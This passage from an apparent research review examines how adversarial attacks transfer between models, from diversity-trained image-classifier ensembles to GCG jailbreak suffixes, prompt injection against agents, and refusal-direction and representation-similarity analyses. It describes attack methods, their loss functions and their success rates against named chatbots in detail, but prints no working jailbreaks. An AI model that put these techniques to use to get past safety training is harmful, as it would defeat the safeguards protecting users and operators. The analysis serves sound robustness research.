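| GAL | 88.3% | 39.8% | 9.3% | 0% |
| DVERGE | 91.3% | 51.0% | 37.4% | 2.2% |
| Adversarial training | 77.2% | 73.2% | 69.1% | 48.2% |

DVERGE lowered ordinary accuracy by only 2.6 percentage points and gave much better protection against transferred attacks than GAL did. But an attacker with full access could still break it almost completely at the larger limit. More attack steps made little difference to these results, so DVERGE doesn't seem to have ADP's problem. It took 10.5 hours to train, while the ordinary ensemble took one hour.

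### Adding smoothness

The bounds in *TRS* imply that turning gradients apart isn't enough if the models' losses are sharply curved. Its training method therefore adds two penalties for every pair of members, F and G:

λ_a · |cos(g_F, g_G)| + λ_b · max over nearby pictures of (‖g_F‖ + ‖g_G‖)

The first penalty uses the absolute value of the cosine, so it favours perpendicular gradients and does not reward opposite ones, which removes the loophole in GAL. The second penalises the largest gradients that a short search finds around each training image, which makes the models smoother throughout that neighbourhood.

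An ensemble trained without the smoothness penalty kept 56.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against a one-step attack with a limit of 0.02, but 0.0% against a 50-step attack with a limit of 0.01. The gradient at the original image had become a poor guide for a single step, but an attack could still easily reach adversarial examples in several steps. Testing only the one-step attack would have made the ensemble look fairly robust.

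With both penalties, TRS kept 50.5% accuracy under the 50-step attack at a limit of 0.01, compared with 37.1% for DVERGE in the same tests. At 0.02, the figures fell to 15.1% and 10.5%. Only TRS and DVERGE produced low transfer between members. Against attacks transferred from ordinary ensembles at a limit of 0.03, TRS kept 65.8% accuracy and DVERGE 49.8%. TRS also had greater drawbacks than DVERGE. Accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 94.1% to 86.7%, and each pass through the training data took almost four times as long as with DVERGE.

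### One attack against all the members

In the DVERGE results, at most 6% of attacks on one member fooled another at a perturbation limit of 0.03, yet a white-box attack on the whole ensemble made it misclassify about 98% of the pictures it would otherwise have got right.

An attack built on one member uses only that member's gradient, while an attack on the ensemble uses the gradients of all its members. If N members have perpendicular gradients of equal length, a step along the sum of those gradients has 1/√N of the white-box effect on each member, which is 58% for three members and 35% for eight. Perpendicular gradients therefore make a joint attack less efficient, but the attacker can often succeed anyway.

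In the earlier example with linear models and 150,528 pixel values, an attack on one model needed to change each value by about 0.0013. A joint attack on N models with unrelated weights needs about 0.0013 · √N, so a limit of 8 pixel steps, or 0.031, allows a single picture to fool around 550 models, even though an attack built on any one of them would affect the others no more than random noise does. Real networks are nonlinear and their gradients differ in length, so 550 is not a reliable estimate for them.

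A transfer matrix can't detect this because each entry depends on the pictures that an attack on the source happened to produce. A joint attack searches the whole allowed region for a picture that breaks several models. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) describes how attackers also use combined gradients to reach models they can't see, since a picture that crosses several known decision boundaries is more likely to cross an unknown one. This takes more time and memory because the attacker has to compute every model's gradient.

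However, fooling an ensemble's averaged prediction is easier than fooling every member. If one of three members gives the wrong label a probability of 99%, and the other two each give the right label 60% and the wrong one 30%, the averages are 53% for the wrong label and 40% for the right one, so the ensemble fails although two of its members are correct. The white-box results for DVERGE and TRS therefore don't measure how often one document could fool both models at the bank that requires both to approve a claim.

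### Newer ensembles and language models

Researchers still use these ideas, often together with adversarial training. *Learning from Peers* (2025) discusses ADP, GAL, DVERGE and TRS as earlier ways to adversarially train an ensemble. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes later methods that add adversarial training against publicly available models, or save time by training with faster but weaker attacks.

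*AdROD* (2026) applies the idea to object detection for self-driving cars. It generates each detector's weights from random noise and uses the same noise to transform the detector's input image. This lowered attack success by an average of 26.3 percentage points compared with varying the weights alone. *CEAR* (2026) combines diverse members with certified robustness, a guarantee that no change up to a certain size will alter the answer. The guarantee also covers joint attacks, which a low transfer rate does not rule out. In its separate test of transferability, however, *CEAR* still attacks one network at a time.

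Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, use joint attacks to measure how much vulnerability a pool of models shares. They count how many different attacks it takes to break a chosen share of the pool, counting a model as broken if at least one attack works on it, and divide by the number of models. To estimate this, they build an attack against all the models at once, remove the models it breaks, and repeat with those that remain. Even with a perfect joint attack, this procedure can use more attacks than necessary (up to about three times as many for a pool of eight), and a weak attack can raise the count further.

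For handwritten digits, pools of classifiers with more varied designs and training took more attacks to break. The researchers then trained a varied pool of 20 classifiers further on 240,000 digits labelled by a single teacher model. The number of attacks needed to break 85% of the pool fell substantially, although the individual models were not noticeably easier to break. All 20 were also trained on the same new images, so the shared data may have mattered as much as the shared teacher.

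Their experiments with language models also made the members more alike instead of training them to differ. They fine-tuned eight models from five developers on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, then on outputs from Claude Opus 4.6. The average number of jailbreaks needed to break all eight fell from 5.4 to 4.1 and then to 3.8. In a less varied pool of six models, it fell from 3.3 to 3.1 and then to 1.7.

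These results are weaker evidence of a growing shared weakness than the digit experiment, because fine-tuning can also make each model easier to break. A model that complies with the plain request counts as broken without any attack. In a pool of ten small models, the measure for breaking 85% of them fell by 15.0%, while average individual robustness fell by 5.3%. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues take this gap as a sign of shared vulnerability, but the two percentages describe different quantities, and weaker models take fewer attacks to break even when they fail independently.

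### Fewer shared weaknesses or harder targets

Ensembles trained with DVERGE and TRS withstood small white-box attacks that defeated ordinary ensembles, so the training did change the models. But part of the fall in transfer probably came from making each member more robust. Yang and colleagues found that altering pictures to match a member's early layers made the individual members more robust, and *TRS* describes DVERGE as essentially a form of adversarial training. TRS smooths every member directly. A low transfer rate alone therefore can't show whether two members share fewer weaknesses or are each harder to attack.

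Adversarial training, which has no diversity penalty, gave far more protection than DVERGE at the larger white-box limit, but it also reduced ordinary accuracy much more. In the TRS experiments, adding TRS to adversarial training raised accuracy under the 50-step attack on CIFAR-10 by only 0.5 to 2.3 percentage points.

Some of the protection against transferred attacks also depended on the source models. When Yang and colleagues built the attacks on new ensembles trained with the same defence, DVERGE's accuracy at a limit of 0.03 fell from 51.0% to 23.8%, and GAL's from 39.8% to 13.8%. The defended ensembles shared fewer weaknesses with ordinary models, but they still shared many with other ensembles trained the same way. If a company bought two models from developers using the same diversity method, attacks could therefore transfer between them much more often than tests with attacks built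 on ordinary models had suggested.

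## Optimised jailbreak suffixes from open to closed language models

In 2023, Zou and colleagues built jailbreaks on small open language models and used them on commercial chatbots. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (2024), Meade, Patel and Reddy found that jailbreaks built by the same method mostly failed to transfer to open models with thorough safety training. The two results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest, but they leave unclear how much of the 2023 transfer came from a weakness that language models share in general.

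### What the search optimises

The method is called Greedy Coordinate Gradient search, or GCG. It looks for a suffix, a short string that the attacker adds to the end of a forbidden request. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and give every possible next token a probability. GCG tries to minimise

L(s) = −log p(a | q + s)

where q is the request, s the suffix and a an opening that agrees to the request, such as "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of what the user asked for. Zou and colleagues left the rest of the reply open because a model that starts by agreeing will usually go on to comply. The opening restates the request because a suffix could otherwise win agreement by changing the subject, for example by asking for a joke instead.

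The search uses the input gradient only to shortlist replacement tokens, because a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes and swapping a token isn't tiny. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) found that on one small open model, picking replacements at random worked at least as well, succeeding about 33% of the time compared with 25% when using the gradient. So gradient alignment, which explains much of the transfer between image classifiers, may explain less of the transfer between language models.

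To find one suffix for many requests and several models, GCG adds up the losses:

L(s) = Σ over models m, Σ over requests q, of −log p_m(a_q | q + s)

Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on 25 requests and up to four source models, two sizes each of Vicuna and Guanaco. A suffix that has to work on several requests and models can't depend on the wording of one request or a quirk of one model, so it should have a better chance of working on a model the attacker has never seen. But all four source models are fine-tuned versions of Meta's LLaMA, so the suffix could still depend on a quirk common to LLaMA models.

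The suffix's success on closed models rose during the first half of the 500-step search and then started to decline, even though the loss on the source models kept falling slowly. The suffix had begun to overfit to the source models, as image attacks can.

### Results by closed model in 2023

Zou and colleagues tested the suffixes on 388 requests that had played no part in the search. These are the success rates they reported in 2023, as percentages:

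| Added to the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude Instant 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| An instruction to start with "Sure, here's" | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| The better of two suffixes built on Vicuna | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| One suffix built on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| Any of four suffixes | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

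The attack, which could use any of four suffixes, worked on 86.6% of requests to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and 2.1% of requests to Anthropic's Claude 2. Even the two Anthropic models differed by nearly 46 percentage points, so a single transfer rate for all closed models would mean very little.

The bottom row describes an attacker who gets four attempts per request, each with a different suffix. One of the four suffixes was the other three joined together. On its own, that long suffix worked 79.6% of the time on GPT-3.5 but only 24.2% on GPT-4, which often failed to interpret the input and returned a request for clarification. These replies count as resistance to the attack, though they probably have little to do with safety training.

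The PaLM 2 figures also use a looser definition of success than the others. Zou and colleagues checked eight replies from PaLM 2 for each prompt and counted a success if any of them complied. As few as 4% of the individual replies could therefore have been harmful, despite the 31.7% in the table.

Adding Guanaco to the source models seems to have raised success against Claude Instant from 2.6% to 37.6%, but the higher figure comes from a single suffix. GCG starts from an arbitrary string and makes random choices during its search, so another run might have produced a much better or worse suffix.

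Zou and colleagues counted a reply as a success if the model made a reasonable attempt to carry out the request, and they noted that judging this could require a human. According to Meade and colleagues, the measure in practice was a check for typical refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry", and a reply without any of them counted as a successful jailbreak.

### Thirteen open models in 2024

Meade and colleagues built new suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco, using the combinations that had worked best in 2023, and tried them on 13 open models. They reported the average over three suffixes for each combination. They also subtracted the success rate of the plain request, counting negative results as zero, and used a different judge, Llama-Guard, a model that classifies replies as harmful or harmless.

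Six of the 13 models were trained for safety with preference optimisation, which uses judgements about which of two replies is better. The suffixes transferred very poorly to these six. The average increase in harmful replies was zero for Gemma-7B, Llama 2 7B and one version of Starling-7B. Some suffixes transferred to MPT-7B and Guanaco-7B, which had no such training, but some of them failed on OpenChat-3.5, which had none either.

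The researchers then built suffixes on the six preference-trained models themselves. Suffixes didn't transfer between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2. This isn't strong evidence that closely related models have different weaknesses, because the suffixes built on the 13B version hardly worked on that version either. They raised its rate of harmful replies by an average of 4 percentage points. When the researchers built three suffixes on both versions at once, two of them produced no harmful replies from either version.

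A transfer rate counts only attacks that succeeded on the source model, and almost none succeeded on Llama 2 13B. The failure in the other direction, from the 7B version, is more informative because GCG works better on that model. In a separate check that used refusal phrases, suffixes built on the 7B version jailbroke it on an average of 50% of the training requests.

### Why the two studies disagree

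A faulty reimplementation of the method is an unlikely explanation, because Meade and colleagues got results similar to those from 2023 when they used the original 388 requests and the refusal-phrase check on four open models. They also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5, but saw little transfer to GPT-4.

Subtracting the plain-request rate doesn't explain much of the disagreement about closed models either, because plain requests to them succeeded at most 8% of the time in 2023. The subtraction matters more for weakly trained open models such as Koala-7B, which gave harmful replies to 32% of the plain requests in the 2024 study.

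The choice of target models seems to matter most. Few of the open targets in 2023 had preference training for safety, and some were very easy to jailbreak. On Pythia-12B, telling the model to start with "Sure, here's" worked nearly every time, and so did the suffixes. The 2024 study added models with safety preference training, on which transfer was most likely to fail.

The two papers also summarise their suffixes' results differently. Zou and colleagues often reported the best of several suffixes, or the share of requests on which any of them worked, while Meade and colleagues reported averages. In the 2024 replication on Llama 2 7B, the best of three suffixes worked on 84.6% of the training requests, close to the 88% reported in 2023. The average was 50.0%, with a standard deviation of 30 points. The best result is a fair measure of the threat, since an attacker can keep only the best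 suffix. But the average is more useful for judging whether two models share a weakness, since one success among many attempts may be luck.

The choice of judge can also greatly change the measured success rate. In one of the 2024 examples, a Starling model agreed to give instructions for stealing from a shop, but then gave advice on how to avoid theft. A check for refusal phrases would probably count this as a jailbreak. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *On the Safety of Open-Sourced Large Language Models*, scored an optimised suffix attack with both a refusal-phrase check and a classifier of harmful content. On ChatGLM2, the attack succeeded 62.5% of the time according to the phrase check and 21.0% according to the classifier. On Vicuna, the two figures were close (73.5% and 76.9%). The judge can therefore change how vulnerable models look relative to each other. However, *AnchorRep*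 (2026) reports that its classifier and the original phrase check gave comparable results on models where it could compare them.

In 2024, Meade and colleagues tested their suffixes on the same 25 requests they had used to build them, whereas the 2023 transfer tests used new requests. Reusing the requests should have made transfer easier to find, so the failures to transfer to preference-trained models are more convincing.

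Both studies found that GCG suffixes work on new requests much more reliably than on new models. In the 2023 study, a suffix optimised on Vicuna-7B worked on 98% of new requests to the same model. In the 2024 study, suffixes that jailbroke models without preference training usually worked on other topics too, including hate speech.

### Vicuna's training on ChatGPT conversations

Preference training can't fully explain poor transfer, because GPT-3.5 had it too and the suffixes still worked. Zou and colleagues argue that they worked because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and was therefore a partial copy of the target.

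The 2023 figures only partly support this. The better suffix built on Vicuna alone worked about equally often on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM 2. A special link between Vicuna and GPT-3.5 should have produced a clearly higher rate on GPT-3.5, even though GPT-4 may resemble GPT-3.5 and the eight replies raise the figure for PaLM 2. The success rate was much higher on GPT-3.5 than on GPT-4 only when the suffix was built on both Vicuna and Guanaco.

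Zou and colleagues proposed a better test, training open models on the outputs of Claude or GPT-4 to see whether transfer to those models improves. They ran a version of it with LLaMA models fine-tuned on Claude's outputs. Suffixes built on these models had a higher average success rate across a group of closed models than suffixes from the other sources. This suggests the choice of teacher matters. But if the explanation is right, transfer should improve to Claude in particular, and an average over several targets can't show whether it did.

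An experiment in the 2024 study, run for another purpose, provides some evidence against the explanation. Meade and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama 2 7B on answers from its chat version. The fine-tuned model refused almost as reliably as the chat version, giving harmful replies to only 0.2% of plain requests, but GCG jailbroke it within a few steps. The researchers then tested suffixes from this model and 20 other sources on the chat version, and almost none transferred, even from the best source. Training on a model's answers is therefore not enough to make attacks transfer to that model, at least when it is hard to jailbreak. It might still help against an easier target such as GPT-3.5.

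Vicuna doesn't seem to be necessary for transfer either. *SALSA* (2026) trained a generator on suffixes from Gemma-2, Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1, and its suffixes jailbroke GPT-3.5 Turbo on 99% of requests, but the attacker got 100 tries per request. If all requests were equally hard and the tries were independent, a 4.5% success rate per try would be enough to reach 99%.

GPT-3.5 may simply be a weak target. *TAO-Attack* (2026), which describes an improved version of GCG, reports that a suffix built on Vicuna-7B worked 82% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo but had low success on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini Flash models. This pattern could arise because GPT-3.5 is weak or because Vicuna learned from ChatGPT. Separating the two explanations would require comparing suffixes from Vicuna with equally strong suffixes from models that had never learned from ChatGPT, to see whether Vicuna's advantage was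 larger on OpenAI's models than elsewhere. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, 2025) instead relates transfer to how a suffix shifts a model's internal activations away from refusal.

### Filters, patches and system prompts

A researcher who sends a suffix to a commercial chatbot is testing a whole system, which may include input and output filters and a system prompt (instructions the company adds to every conversation). Meade and colleagues gave this as a reason for basing their conclusions on open models.

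Zou and colleagues suspected that Claude's chat website, unlike Anthropic's API, had a filter that blocked some requests before they reached the model. Such a filter can hide a shared weakness. If a model would comply with 50% of the attacks but a filter blocks 90% of them at random, the measured success rate is 5%. Filters can also make models look more alike than they are. If two companies both block nonsense strings, two very different models will appear equally resistant to GCG.

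Companies can also change a system before or after a paper comes out. Zou and colleagues told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic about their results before publication and expected their published examples to stop working. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that a repeat of some of the 2023 tests did not reproduce the figures for GPT-4 and, to a lesser extent, PaLM 2. It names patches by OpenAI and Google as the most plausible cause. The repeat was a single trial, so chance may have contributed, but a patch would also fit the weak transfer to GPT-4 that Meade and colleagues found.

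A patch that blocks particular suffixes would lower the transfer rate without removing the weakness. Researchers could check for such a patch by generating new suffixes with the same method and testing them alongside the old ones. If only the old ones fail, the company has probably blocked those strings. If both fail, the model may have become more robust or the company may have added a more general filter, and an outsider can't easily tell which.

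A filter protects a bank that relies on two models as long as it stays in place, so the attack's success rate against the whole system is the right measure of the bank's risk. That rate is much less useful for deciding whether the two underlying models share a weakness.

### Suffix transfer in 2025 and 2026

Some newer papers still report substantial transfer to closed models, but the suffixes often add less than the reported rates suggest, because some plain requests succeed without them. *Semantic Representation Attack against Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports that transferred GCG suffixes raised the success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo from 35.0% to 55.8% for standard requests, but lowered it from 62.0% to 54.5% for requests that came with background text.

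*Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that suffixes built on Llama 2 worked 17% of the time on GPT-4 and 15.5% on GPT-3.5, but only 9% on Llama 2 itself. The paper takes this as a sign of fundamental weaknesses shared across model architectures. But if the tests used the same requests, at least 8 of the 17 percentage points on GPT-4, nearly half of the successes, came from attacks that failed on Llama 2. Those successes can't be cases of one exploit breaking both models, and GPT-4 may have answered some of those requests without any suffix.

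*SlotGCG* (2026) reports that suffix tokens from a GCG variant built on Vicuna-7B also transfer to newer closed models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It claims they work about as well on these models as the 2023 suffixes did on their targets, or better.

The 2026 results for open models are mostly negative. In *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026), suffixes built on Mistral-7B never worked on Google's Gemma models. *AnchorRep* reports that GCG succeeded 77% of the time when run directly on Mistral but only 5% on Llama-3-8B, so transfer to or from Llama-3 would look low however much it had in common with other models. *Snare* (2026) found almost no transfer in either direction between a base model and a fine-tuned version of it, but the fine-tuning was a defence designed to disrupt suffix searches. Ordinary fine-tuning might have much less effect.

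In 2026, Hofer and colleagues ran one of the more careful tests, using GCG for prompt injection rather than jailbreaks. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the attacker's action, like sending a message, so the results didn't depend on a judge's reading of a reply. The researchers built the attacks on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, kept those that worked on it at least some of the time, and reran them on that model and seven others.

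| Model | Attacks built for one task | Attacks built for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% each | under 2% each |

Attacks transferred well to much larger models in the same family but rarely to models from other companies. Attacks built for many tasks kept more of their success on the other Qwen models, which fits the idea that attacks found through a broader search rely less on quirks of the source model. Hofer and colleagues suggest that Gemini may share more exploitable structure with Qwen than the other closed models do. Gemini may also just follow planted instructions more readily, and testing attacks built on other source models would help distinguish these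 explanations.

The newest closed models in these tests, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025, so the results may not hold for the leading models of late 2026. GPT-5 was also still vulnerable to prompt injection, despite the poor transfer. Hofer and colleagues used another language model to write injections and revise them based on GPT-5's behaviour. Fewer than 5% of the runs succeeded, but the best version of this attack worked at least once in four separate attempts on 30% of the tasks.

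## Refusal directions and similar representations as carriers of jailbreaks

Input gradients explain much of the transfer between image classifiers but seem to matter less for text. Jailbreak researchers have therefore turned to activations, the numbers that a model's layers compute as it reads a prompt. Some study how a suffix moves a single model's activations away from refusal, while others study whether jailbreaks transfer better between models that organise their activations in similar ways.

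### The refusal direction

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that refusal in several open models depends largely on a single direction in their activations. To find it, a researcher gives the model n harmful and m harmless requests, records the activations at the last token of each, and subtracts one average from the other:

v = (1/n) · Σ a_harmful − (1/m) · Σ a_harmless

Each layer has its own direction v, and the researcher keeps the one that changes the model's behaviour most. Adding this direction to the activations makes the model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model refuse fewer harmful ones. The direction therefore helps cause refusals rather than just accompanying them.

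Ball and six co-authors used this direction to study GCG suffixes. If a stands for the activations on a plain request and a′ for the activations after a suffix has been added, their three measures are:

| Measure | Formula | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | a · v | How far the plain request already points towards refusal |
| Suffix push | a · v − a′ · v | How far the suffix moves the activations away from refusal |
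| Orthogonal shift | Length of the part of a′ − a perpendicular to v | How far the suffix moves them in other directions |

Suppose a model had only two activations, with v = (2, 0). A plain request gives (2.5, 2), and the same request with a suffix gives (1, 4). The refusal connectivity is 5, the suffix push is 5 − 2 = 3, and the orthogonal shift is 2.

### Which suffixes work on other requests

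The researchers ran GCG 100 times on each of 100 harmful questions, using a different random seed each time. This produced 10,000 suffixes for each of four models: Qwen 2.5 3B, Vicuna 13B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.2 1B. They tried every suffix on the 99 questions it wasn't built for, or 990,000 combinations per model. They used a language model to judge the replies, and a person who checked 2,000 of its judgments agreed with 98.65% of them.

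Most of this experiment tests universality, meaning whether a suffix works on other requests to the same model. A much smaller part, with 9,900 combinations in each direction, tests whether suffixes from one model work on another.

The researchers then fitted a logistic regression that uses all three measures to predict whether a suffix works. Each coefficient below is the change in the log-odds of a jailbreak when one measure rises by one standard deviation and the other two stay the same.

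| Measure | Qwen | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3.2 | Llama 3.2 suffixes on Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (not significant) | −1.26 |
| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 | 1.34 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Suffix push had the largest effect on every model except Vicuna. On Qwen, a typical suffix and request with average values on all three measures had about a 3% chance of producing a jailbreak, and one standard deviation more push raised this to 39%. On Llama 3.2, the same increase raised the chance only from 0.14% to 0.41%. The three measures and their interactions accounted for 69% of the variation in success on Qwen but only 19% on Llama 3.2, so the refusal direction predicts jailbreak success much better on some models than on others.

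Refusal connectivity looked unimportant for three of the four models when the researchers tested it alone. This may be because the formula for push contains a · v, so a request that starts out closer to refusal also has further to move. When they compared requests with the same push, which removes this effect, high connectivity made a jailbreak significantly less likely on every model except Llama 3.2.

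The researchers measured how similar requests were in meaning, using the model's own activations and a separate program that represents the meaning of sentences as lists of numbers. Suffixes worked slightly more often on requests similar to the one they were built for, but similarity explained less than 5% of the variation in every case. A suffix built for a question about hacking may therefore work about as well on a question about poison as on another about hacking.

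The strong result for push is partly to be expected, because the researchers measured it with the suffix already in place, just before the model began its reply, and along a direction known to control refusal. These choices put the measurement close to the outcome it predicts. The result helps show how a successful suffix works, but none of the three measures compares two models, so they can't explain why a suffix that pushes one model away from refusal also pushes another.

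Ball and co-authors also tried to change the success rate directly. They had Vicuna reword each request in ten ways and found that versions closer to refusal were harder to jailbreak, though the correlations were weak (−0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2). They then altered GCG's loss on Llama 3.2 to favour suffixes with more push. The best of six settings raised the success rate from 1.38% to 2.14%, while the two strongest settings lowered it to about 1%. Favouring a larger orthogonal shift raised the success rate from 1.45% to 2.65% at best. These results support a causal role for both push and orthogonal shift, though picking the best of six settings probably exaggerates the gains. The researchers tested the altered suffixes only on the model they were built for.

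### From Llama 3.2 to Qwen and back

Suffixes built on Llama 3.2 transferred to Qwen more often than the reverse. So few suffixes built on Qwen worked on Llama 3.2 that the regression showed no significant effects in that direction.

One possible reason is that a suffix has to push Llama 3.2 further to get it past refusal. A suffix strong enough to do that would push Qwen further than necessary, while one that barely works on Qwen would fail on Llama 3.2. Image attacks fall short on other models in the same way when they stop just past the source model's decision boundary.

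But Qwen was also the easiest of the four models to jailbreak with suffixes built on itself, so it might be an easy target for suffixes built on any model. Testing it with suffixes from Vicuna and Llama 2 would help separate the two explanations. The comparison also included suffixes that had failed on their source model, so some successes on Qwen may not show one exploit breaking both models.

### Comparing models from the inside

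A refusal direction found in one model may be useless in another, even if the two models behave identically. Suppose someone copies a model, shuffles the order of its internal activations and adjusts the weights to match. The copy gives the same answer to every prompt, so every text jailbreak transfers. But subtracting the original's refusal direction from the copy's activations changes the wrong ones.

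*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) proves a result of this kind for two networks that compute the same function through different representations. It also reports that attacks acting directly on language models' activations jailbroke the models they were built for but failed to transfer to others. A sensible comparison of two models therefore should not depend on the arbitrary way each one numbers its activations.

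Angell, Brinkmann and He (2026) use such a comparison in *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, which argues that jailbreaks transfer because models represent prompts in similar ways. An earlier version, *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (2025), describes the method in detail. The researchers fed 10,000 harmless prompts to each model and recorded the activations at the last token, four-fifths of the way through the layers. For every prompt, they listed the 100 others with the closest activations. If G_A and G_B are the sets of all such neighbour pairs in models A and B, the similarity of the models is

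m(A, B) = |G_A ∩ G_B| / |G_A ∪ G_B|

The similarity is the number of pairs that appear in both sets, divided by the number that appear in at least one. If the two models share 60 of each prompt's 100 neighbours, the similarity is 60/140, or 0.43. Unrelated lists would share about one neighbour in 100, for a similarity of 0.005. Shuffling or rotating a model's activations doesn't change the similarity, because the distances between prompts stay the same.

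Angell and colleagues chose that depth because it predicted transfer best, so the relationship between similarity and transfer looks somewhat stronger than it would at a depth chosen in advance.

### How well one model's failures predict another's

The study covered 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. The researchers applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts, and sampled ten replies to each prompt from each model. A judge scored every reply from 0 to 1 for how harmful and useful it was. A jailbreak's strength is the average score of its ten replies, and the jailbreak succeeds if at least one reply scores 0.5 or higher.

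The prompts came from an existing collection, so the "source" is the model whose results the researchers used to predict those of another model, the "target". For each of the 380 ordered pairs of models, they used the AUROC to measure how well a jailbreak's strength on the source predicted its success on the target. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen prompt that succeeded on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen prompt that failed. It is 0.5 for a useless predictor and 1 for a perfect one.

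The AUROC compares successes with failures on the same target, so unlike a raw transfer rate, it isn't high just because most jailbreaks work on that target. But it can still be high for reasons that have little to do with the particular source and target. If some of the 33 strategies are useless against every model, any source will correctly rank them below the others.

Pairs of similar models always had fairly high AUROCs, averaged over the two directions. Some pairs of dissimilar models had low scores, but others scored as high as similar pairs. In this sample, high similarity was therefore sufficient but not necessary for one model's weaknesses to predict the other's. Models that represent prompts differently may still be vulnerable to the same jailbreak strategies if their safety training has the same gaps, or if a few strategies work on nearly every model.

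The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, which Angell and colleagues take as a sign that it strengthens with scale. But only six models are that large. Averaging the two directions of transfer leaves 15 pairs, and in four of them both models come from the same family.

In a talk about the work, Angell (2026) called the overall correlation loose and said that similarity might be a proxy for something else. Models from the same family were more similar, perhaps because they had learned from the same data or from one another. They probably also had similar safety training. Comparing only models from different families with similar capabilities would help rule out shared training as the explanation, although three families don't provide many such pairs. Most of the 20 models are small, and the results may not hold for today's leading closed models.

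Someone in the audience also objected that a model's activations on harmless prompts may be almost the same before and after refusal training, even though it refuses far more afterwards. The two versions would then score as nearly identical on the measure, although the earlier one needs no jailbreak. Angell replied that using harmless prompts makes any correlation with jailbreaks more impressive, since the measure contains no information about refusal. That seems fair, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a correlation across 20 safety-trained models is little evidence of what happens when safety training differs greatly.

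### Making two models more alike

Angell and colleagues tested whether similarity causes transfer by using distillation to make some models more similar. Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher model's answers. The 2025 version describes three student-teacher pairs, and the two models in each pair came from different families. The student learned from the teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, and the teacher answered no harmful requests. The student also trained on 5,120 of its own refusals, because ordinary fine-tuning tends to weaken safety training.

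| Teacher | Student | Rise in similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 2.5 14B | From 0.28 to 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.10 to 0.12 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.10 to 0.12 |

This means that the first pair of models went from agreeing on about 44 of each prompt's 100 neighbours to about 59. Distillation within a family barely changed similarity, presumably because those models were already very similar.

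Jailbreaks that were strong on the student then transferred to the teacher more often in all three pairs, both for the fixed collection of prompts and for new suffixes built on the student with GCG. The gains were small for the smallest models and larger for the biggest pair, though Angell thinks the student's size probably matters more than the teacher's.

The transfer rate on the fixed collection could rise only because distillation changed which prompts were strong on the student. The teacher did not change, so the same number of prompts broke it before and after. For example, if 200 prompts break the student and 80 of them also break the teacher, the transfer rate is 40%. If the distilled student learns to resist 50 prompts that never worked on the teacher, the rate rises to 80 in 150, or 53%, without any new exploits.

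One well-known role-play prompt worked very well on Qwen 2.5 7B but not on Llama 3.1 8B. After Qwen was trained on Llama's harmless answers, it became much more resistant to the prompt. Angell warned against drawing broad conclusions from this example, which concerns only one of the 33 strategies, but it suggests that a student model can pick up some of its teacher's resistance as well as its weaknesses.

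The GCG results are better evidence of shared exploits because the attacks were new and the teacher could fail on more of them than before. But besides changing the similarity score, distillation makes the student write more like its teacher, and the suffix search targeted a harmful reply written by the student. The suffixes may therefore have steered the teacher towards wording it was already likely to use. Training the same student on a third model's answers would show whether the gain was specific to the teacher.

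Despite an apparent conflict, this result also seems compatible with Meade and colleagues' failure to get suffixes to transfer to Llama 2 from a model trained on its answers, because Llama 2 was very hard to break from any source. Distillation can make a source's attacks better suited to a target without making the target any weaker.

### Personas and ciphers

Angell and colleagues also found that persona prompts transferred far more often than cipher prompts. A persona prompt asks the model to play a role or gives it a reason to help, while a cipher prompt disguises the request, for example by removing its vowels. They argue that persona prompts exploit representations of ordinary language that models largely share, whereas ciphers rely on quirks of individual models.

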